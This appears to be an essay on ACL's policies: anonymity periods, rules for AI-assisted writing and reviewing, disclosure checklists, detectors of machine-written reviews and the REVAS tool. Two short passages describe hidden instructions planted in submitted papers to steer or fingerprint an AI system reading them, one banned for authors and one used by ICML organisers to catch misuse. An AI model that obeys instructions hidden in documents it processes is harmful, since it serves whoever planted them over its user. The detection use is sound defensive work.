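In April 2024 ACL Rolling Review (ARR) changed its data collection procedure because the existing data leaned towards successful papers. Authors now decide whether to contribute their data at submission, before they know the outcome, and can change their minds during review. ARR's *Data Collection Protocol for ARR-DC* makes every paper eligible, including those that no conference accepts, but keeps the data on unaccepted papers confidential for two years after submission. In March 2026 ARR told authors that a communication error had led it to release the first of this data too early. The material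 came from the April and June 2024 cycles and should have stayed confidential until June 2026.

Pranav and colleagues studied only accepted papers. They reasoned that because these had all met the same standard, differences in score would reflect the reviewers' behaviour rather than the papers' merit. But accepted papers vary a lot in quality, and reviewers may be more likely to recognise the best ones. The sample also excludes the people whom bias hurts most, such as an unknown author who loses a place to a famous one.

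### Whether the ban protected less prominent researchers

Pranav and colleagues conclude that the anonymity period did not protect under-represented researchers. They note that being known raised scores only in the first tier, and that first-tier papers with early preprints received slightly weaker reviews. They argue that anonymity did more to protect well-resourced researchers from poor feedback than to protect others from bias.

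This does not follow from the scores. As with Goldberg's borderline papers, when first-tier authors get a bonus, others can lose their places even if their own scores never change. The study's main result therefore supports anonymity, and it supports the ban to the extent that the ban kept names hidden.

The reviews also provide almost no basis for comparing the two rules. The earliest are from the EMNLP cycle of late 2023, only months before the ban ended, and nearly all the rest date from after it ended. To test the ban, researchers would need to find out whether the advantage of well-known authors grew once it was lifted.

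The conclusion therefore rests mostly on 75 survey responses, which came from a mailing list for the field and from groups for under-represented researchers. About three quarters of respondents agreed that sharing preprints before review benefits well-resourced institutions more than others, and 8% disagreed. Among the 21 respondents from third-tier institutions, 86% agreed and nobody disagreed. Respondents were less sure that they had been affected themselves. Asked about the reviews of their own papers, 46% thought preprinting made no difference, 29% thought it helped them and 12% thought it hurt.

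With so few volunteers, we can learn little from these percentages about a society of more than 10,000 members. Even in a larger survey, people would tend to notice the drawbacks of an embargo more than its benefits. Authors know when a rule makes them wait four months to post a paper, but they can't know whether a reviewer would have given a rival a higher score if the rival's preprint had been online. Their belief that the embargo did nothing for them is therefore weak evidence that it did nothing.

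The 14 interviews have a similar limit. Some interviewees came from the survey, and the researchers approached others because they were community leaders or had been vocal. They did not recruit people who had entered the field after the ban ended, since those people had no experience of it.

The interviews are more useful on what else holds back researchers outside the large laboratories. A participant from North Africa considered conference fees and travel a greater obstacle than any anonymity policy. Others described random or careless reviews and confusion about how ARR works. Pranav and colleagues make recommendations that are sensible whether or not the ban worked: cheaper registration for those with fewer resources, mentoring through the review process and more sponsorship for diversity programmes, which had eight sponsors at ACL 2022 and one at ACL 2025.

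The study's closing discussion is more qualified than its verdict. In it, the researchers accept that anonymity reduced some of the advantages that well-resourced researchers gain from preprints and self-promotion, but they report no evidence that the ban protected under-represented researchers. The second statement fairly describes their results, but it is weaker than showing that the ban failed, which their data could not have done.

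Donated reviews will probably never settle the matter, because the collection from the years of the ban contains no rejected papers. ACL's internal records do include rejected papers, and the society's standing committee on reviewing could use those records to compare how papers from prominent and obscure institutions fared before and after the change.

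## AI assistance in writing papers and reviews

When Gurevych became president in January 2023, ChatGPT had been public for about a month. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which is separate from the ACL, responded in its 2023 call for papers by banning text generated by a large language model, except text presented as part of an experiment.

Many researchers objected on Twitter, and VentureBeat collected their complaints. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked whether small and medium-sized models were fine, since spell checkers and predictive keyboards are language models too. Ethan Perez of the AI company Anthropic wrote that the rule "disproportionately impacts my collaborators who are not native English speakers". Margaret Mitchell, who later spoke on Gurevych's panel, thought conferences should instead encourage these tools, because the tools help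 researchers who find writing in English difficult.

ICML's program chairs soon explained, in *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM*, that they were banning text produced entirely by a model, and that authors could still use one to lightly edit their own writing. Plagiarism was a main worry, because nobody had settled whether a model's output was new or merely derivative, or whether it belonged to the user, the developer or the people whose writing had trained the model. The chairs preferred to be cautious for a year. They had no plans to run detection software, and would investigate a paper only if someone raised a serious concern about it.

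This answered most of the objection about language, since a researcher with rough English could have it corrected. But a researcher who gave a model detailed notes and asked for a finished paragraph still had a problem, because the model would have written the sentences even though the ideas were the researcher's.

### What ACL 2023 asked authors to disclose

On 10 January the program chairs of ACL 2023 instead asked authors to disclose their use of writing assistants. They added a question about this to the Responsible NLP Checklist, a form on data, code and ethics that authors had been completing since NAACL 2022. Reviewers could read the answers and refer worrying papers for ethics review, but the chairs did not intend the answers to lead to automatic rejection. They wanted authors to think about what they were doing while the field worked out its norms.

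In its policy on AI writing assistance, ACL went through the cases that people were arguing about on social media.

| Use of AI | What ACL 2023 asked of authors |
|---|---|
| Polishing or paraphrasing their own text | No disclosure of tools that help only with language |
| Predictive keyboards and similar short suggestions | No disclosure |
| Searching for literature | Read and discuss the papers, cite them accurately and beware of biased suggestions |
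| Writing about well-known ideas | Identify the text, and convince reviewers that it is accurate and properly cited |
| Suggesting new research ideas | Acknowledge the model and look for earlier sources of the idea |
| Supplying new ideas and the text as well | Discouraged, though authors could argue their case to reviewers |
| Writing code | Acknowledge the tool and the extent of its use, and check for plagiarism |

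The first two rows answer LeCun's question. The chairs were less sure that polishing always helped people writing in a second language, because those not fluent enough to notice that a model had changed their meaning might do better with their own simpler English.

The chairs' strictest advice concerned models that supplied both an idea and its execution. They reasoned that a person who did that would be a co-author, which a model cannot be. Mitchell had suggested listing ChatGPT as "something like an author or an acknowledged peer", perhaps in a footnote. She and the chairs disagreed about what to call the model, but both wanted readers to know what it had done.

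An author who has ChatGPT polish a paper's introduction should check that its meaning has not changed, but need not disclose the help. If ChatGPT drafts the related-work section, the author has to say so, because that section is mostly text about known ideas. The author also has to read the papers it cites, correct any errors and credit the source of any copied wording. If the draft divides earlier research in a way the author had not thought of, and the author builds the paper around that division, the model has contributed an idea. The author should acknowledge this and find out who proposed the division first.

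The checklist asked whether authors had used AI writing assistants at all, and the chairs wanted details if authors had used them "in any way". But the chairs exempted tools that helped only with language, so a careful author who had used AI only to polish an introduction could reasonably have answered either yes or no.

The program chairs signed the policy and wrote that they had expanded the checklist "in consultation with the ACL exec". Gurevych had headed that board for less than two weeks, and some of the consultation may have taken place before she took over. Leading the board that the chairs consulted is not enough to credit her with the choice of disclosure over a ban.

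### From advice to rules for reviewers

The same chairs, Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, set a separate rule for reviewers in *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies*. Reviewers could use AI to rephrase a review, check a proof or explain an unfamiliar concept, but they still had to read the whole paper and decide for themselves what to say about it. The chairs "highly discourage[d]" reviewers from using services such as ChatGPT, because submissions and reviews are confidential and these services kept the text that users entered.

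These rules applied to only one conference. A lasting policy for the society's conferences and journals came in June 2024, when the Executive Committee, of which Gurevych was still a member, approved the *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* by Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024). All three co-chair the society's publication ethics committee. The Executive Committee has since approved three further versions, the latest in September 2025.

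The current version turns much of the earlier advice for reviewers into prohibitions. Reviewers may not have a model write the first draft of a review, and meta-reviewers must also supply their own arguments. Nobody may paste a submission, or even their own review, into a commercial chatbot or other tool that stores users' text. Reviewers may still get help with language from tools that don't store it.

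Cahill and colleagues kept the 2023 categories for authors, with small changes. The exemption from disclosure now covers tools that help only with "proofreading", whereas the earlier one covered help with language in general. They dropped the explicit advice against letting a model supply both ideas and text, but they still rule out a model as co-author.

They also said that an author must contribute substantially to the work, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to answer for its accuracy and integrity. A model can do much of the first two, but it cannot take responsibility if a result is wrong. That seems the best reason not to list it as an author, however much it contributes.

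Under ACL Rolling Review's application of the policy, authors must describe any use of generative AI for writing or coding in the submission checklist and give details in the acknowledgements. In the earlier example, the author would now disclose the AI use in the related-work section in both places, but would add the acknowledgement only after review because it might reveal who wrote the paper. The polished introduction may still fall under the proofreading exemption, but disclosing it would be safer.

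The penalties have also grown. ARR can reject a paper without review if its checklist is misleading or if it contains hidden instructions meant to influence an AI system reading it. Since May 2025, reviewers who submit machine-written reviews have risked losing the right to submit their own papers, or commit them to a conference, in the next cycle.

### What authors disclose

ACL 2023 published authors' checklists with their papers, but the practice then lapsed until EMNLP 2025. ARR announced its return in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), hoping that authors would think harder about their answers if everyone could see them.

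Researchers have used the published forms to study how authors respond. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined 3,216 papers from EMNLP 2025 and their checklists, and found statements about AI use for 40% of the papers. This figure does not measure compliance, because nobody knows how many other authors used AI without disclosing it, and those who used it only to correct grammar did not have to disclose it.

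Of the papers with a statement, 81% mentioned editing and 23% mentioned code. Only 2.5% mentioned generating synthetic data, which can affect a paper's results directly. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists and found nearly the reverse order of priorities. Respondents thought that authors should usually disclose synthetic data (an average of 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5) but rarely needed to disclose editing. Most disclosures therefore describe the kind of help that readers care least about. This does not prove that authors are hiding the more serious uses, since far more people probably use a model to fix their prose than to create a dataset.

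The statements also gave little detail. About nine in ten were one or two sentences long, and only 2% included a declaration that the authors took responsibility for the result, although 71% of survey respondents expected one. At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference with a similar requirement, 95 submissions contained the same statement word for word. The statement was thorough, but it is unlikely to have described all 95 projects accurately.

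Disclosure can also bring back the problem that critics saw in ICML's ban. An author who discloses using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language, and a biased reviewer could hold that against them. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures about language help until the review is over. This would fit with double-blind review, and reviewers would lose little useful information.

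*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) looked at how carefully authors had completed the same EMNLP forms. In the main track, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained at least one contradiction, such as denying any use of datasets or software and then describing their documentation. The study's abstract, however, gives the figure as 6%.

In 324 main-track checklists, authors who had used an AI assistant answered "no" when asked whether they had included information about it. Jinnath and Zhao counted 44% of the explanations as too brief, meaning ten words or fewer. Length is a poor test here, because "We used ChatGPT only to correct grammar" has seven words and gives a reviewer all the necessary information. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness, and ARR could prevent many of them if its form disabled questions that do not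 apply.

### Machine-written reviews and how to detect them

Reviewers began using these tools at about the same time as authors. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that models had substantially altered or written between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences, including EMNLP 2023. The ACL Rolling Review guidelines cite a study that found more generated text in reviews submitted close to the deadline, and in those whose writers were less confident or less likely to reply to authors. This suggests that many reviewers used the tools because they were short of time or interest, and not simply for help with English.

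ACL's rule is hard to enforce because it depends on how a reviewer used the model. Saha and colleagues tested whether five detectors could tell these uses apart, starting with reviews written before 2018, which no chatbot could have influenced. They had models polish some of these and write other reviews from scratch. The best detector, a commercial system called Pangram, caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and mislabelled none of the untouched human ones. It also labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written, even though a policy like ACL's allows polishing.

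At that rate, if the reviewers at ACL 2023 had written all 12,606 of their reviews themselves and then polished them, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 390. ARR can use a detector to decide which reviews deserve a closer look, but it would need other evidence before punishing anyone.

In 2026, ICML's organisers tried another method, hiding instructions in the submitted papers so that a model given the file would leave a recognisable pattern in its review. This catches reviewers who upload the paper, without penalising those who only ask for help with a finished draft of their review. Organisers may therefore hide text in papers although authors may not, which is defensible as long as the purpose is to catch misuse and not to influence the verdict.

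There is some evidence that machine-written reviews also affect how papers fare. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 human-written and 9,000 machine-written reviews from ICLR 2026. The machine-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones, and emphasised different strengths and weaknesses. However, the two groups may have reviewed papers of different quality. The study also used a detector to separate them, so some reviews classified as machine-written may have been written by people and polished by a model.

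In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) used three language models to review 50 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers had given these papers an average score of 4.3. GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and two open models, Llama 4 and Qwen3, gave 7.9. GPT-5 ranked the papers in roughly the same order as the human reviewers (a correlation of 0.62), while the other two models showed no significant agreement with them.

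GPT-5's reviews also included 46% of the concerns that human reviewers had treated as essential, but they were more than seven times as long as the human reviews. Adjusted for length, they covered about as many of the human reviewers' criticisms as another human's review would. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The GPT-5 results suggest that a model can be useful for finding problems in a paper even if it shouldn't yet be trusted to decide whether the paper is good enough.

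Conferences differ on whether reviewers may use AI. Of the 63 AI and NLP conferences whose policies Fichtl and colleagues checked in May 2026, 32 allowed reviewers some use of AI, 13 prohibited it and 17 had no policy. Only AAAI 2026 ran its own system, which gave every main-track submission a clearly labelled AI review.

### Gurevych's approach to AI in reviewing

In her research, Gurevych takes a position between banning AI assistance and automating peer review. In January 2024, just after her presidency ended, she co-organised a seminar on peer review at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The seminar led to *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024), which she wrote with Ilia Kuznetsov and many others. ACL Rolling Review describes the paper as a white paper with a roadmap for future research.

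The paper covers peer review from the submission deadline to the final revision, and discusses where language technology could help at each step and where it should not interfere. It focuses on assisting the people who run the process and write reviews. This assistance could include many tools besides a chatbot that writes a report, such as software that matches papers to suitable reviewers.

Later work has explored ways to help with the reasoning in a review. In STRICTA, Gurevych, Nils Dycke and colleagues broke the critical assessment of a text into structured steps so that people could see how a judgement was reached. Her European research grant, InterText, also funded *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), on how language models could help reviewers comment on a paper's novelty. ARR lets authors report a reviewer who dismisses their work as "not novel" without naming an earlier paper. Finding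 that earlier paper is a sensible job for a machine, because a person can then read it and check the claim.

The clearest example of this division of labour is REVAS, a tool developed at Gurevych's university in Darmstadt and at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. ARR first encouraged reviewers to try it in March 2026, according to *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026). The Executive Committee is supporting the project, which is due to run for two years.

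A reviewer writes a draft and pastes it into REVAS, which comments on qualities such as whether the authors could act on the criticism or verify it, and whether its tone is acceptable. It does not suggest what the review should say, and it works without the paper, though reviewers can attach it. The models run on university computers and nothing goes to a commercial provider, so reviewers can get help with a draft without breaking ACL's confidentiality rule.

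Some people would object even to this much help. ARR's guidelines warn that reviews that sound like ChatGPT reduce faith in peer review, and tell reviewers that their thoughts are more welcome in their own voice, "even if with linguistic imperfections". Feedback on a draft seems less open to this complaint than automatic rewriting, because the reviewer still has to make the changes. But a tool that checks only the draft can't check whether the reviewer has understood the paper, so it may miss that a specific, polite and well-organised criticism is wrong.

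Supporters of fuller automation can instead object that REVAS does too little. It may improve a review, but the reviewer must still read the paper and write the draft, and then also deal with REVAS's comments. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and has described the result as a reviewing crisis. A system like AAAI's can produce a report on every paper.

The models' generous scores are a good reason not to let such reports replace human ones, but a weaker reason to reject an extra, labelled report that points out possible errors. ACL has instead chosen to limit demand for reviews. Its Executive Committee approved a policy that, from October 2026, caps submissions at the number ARR's reviewers can handle and guarantees a review only to papers submitted with a qualified person to help with the reviewing.
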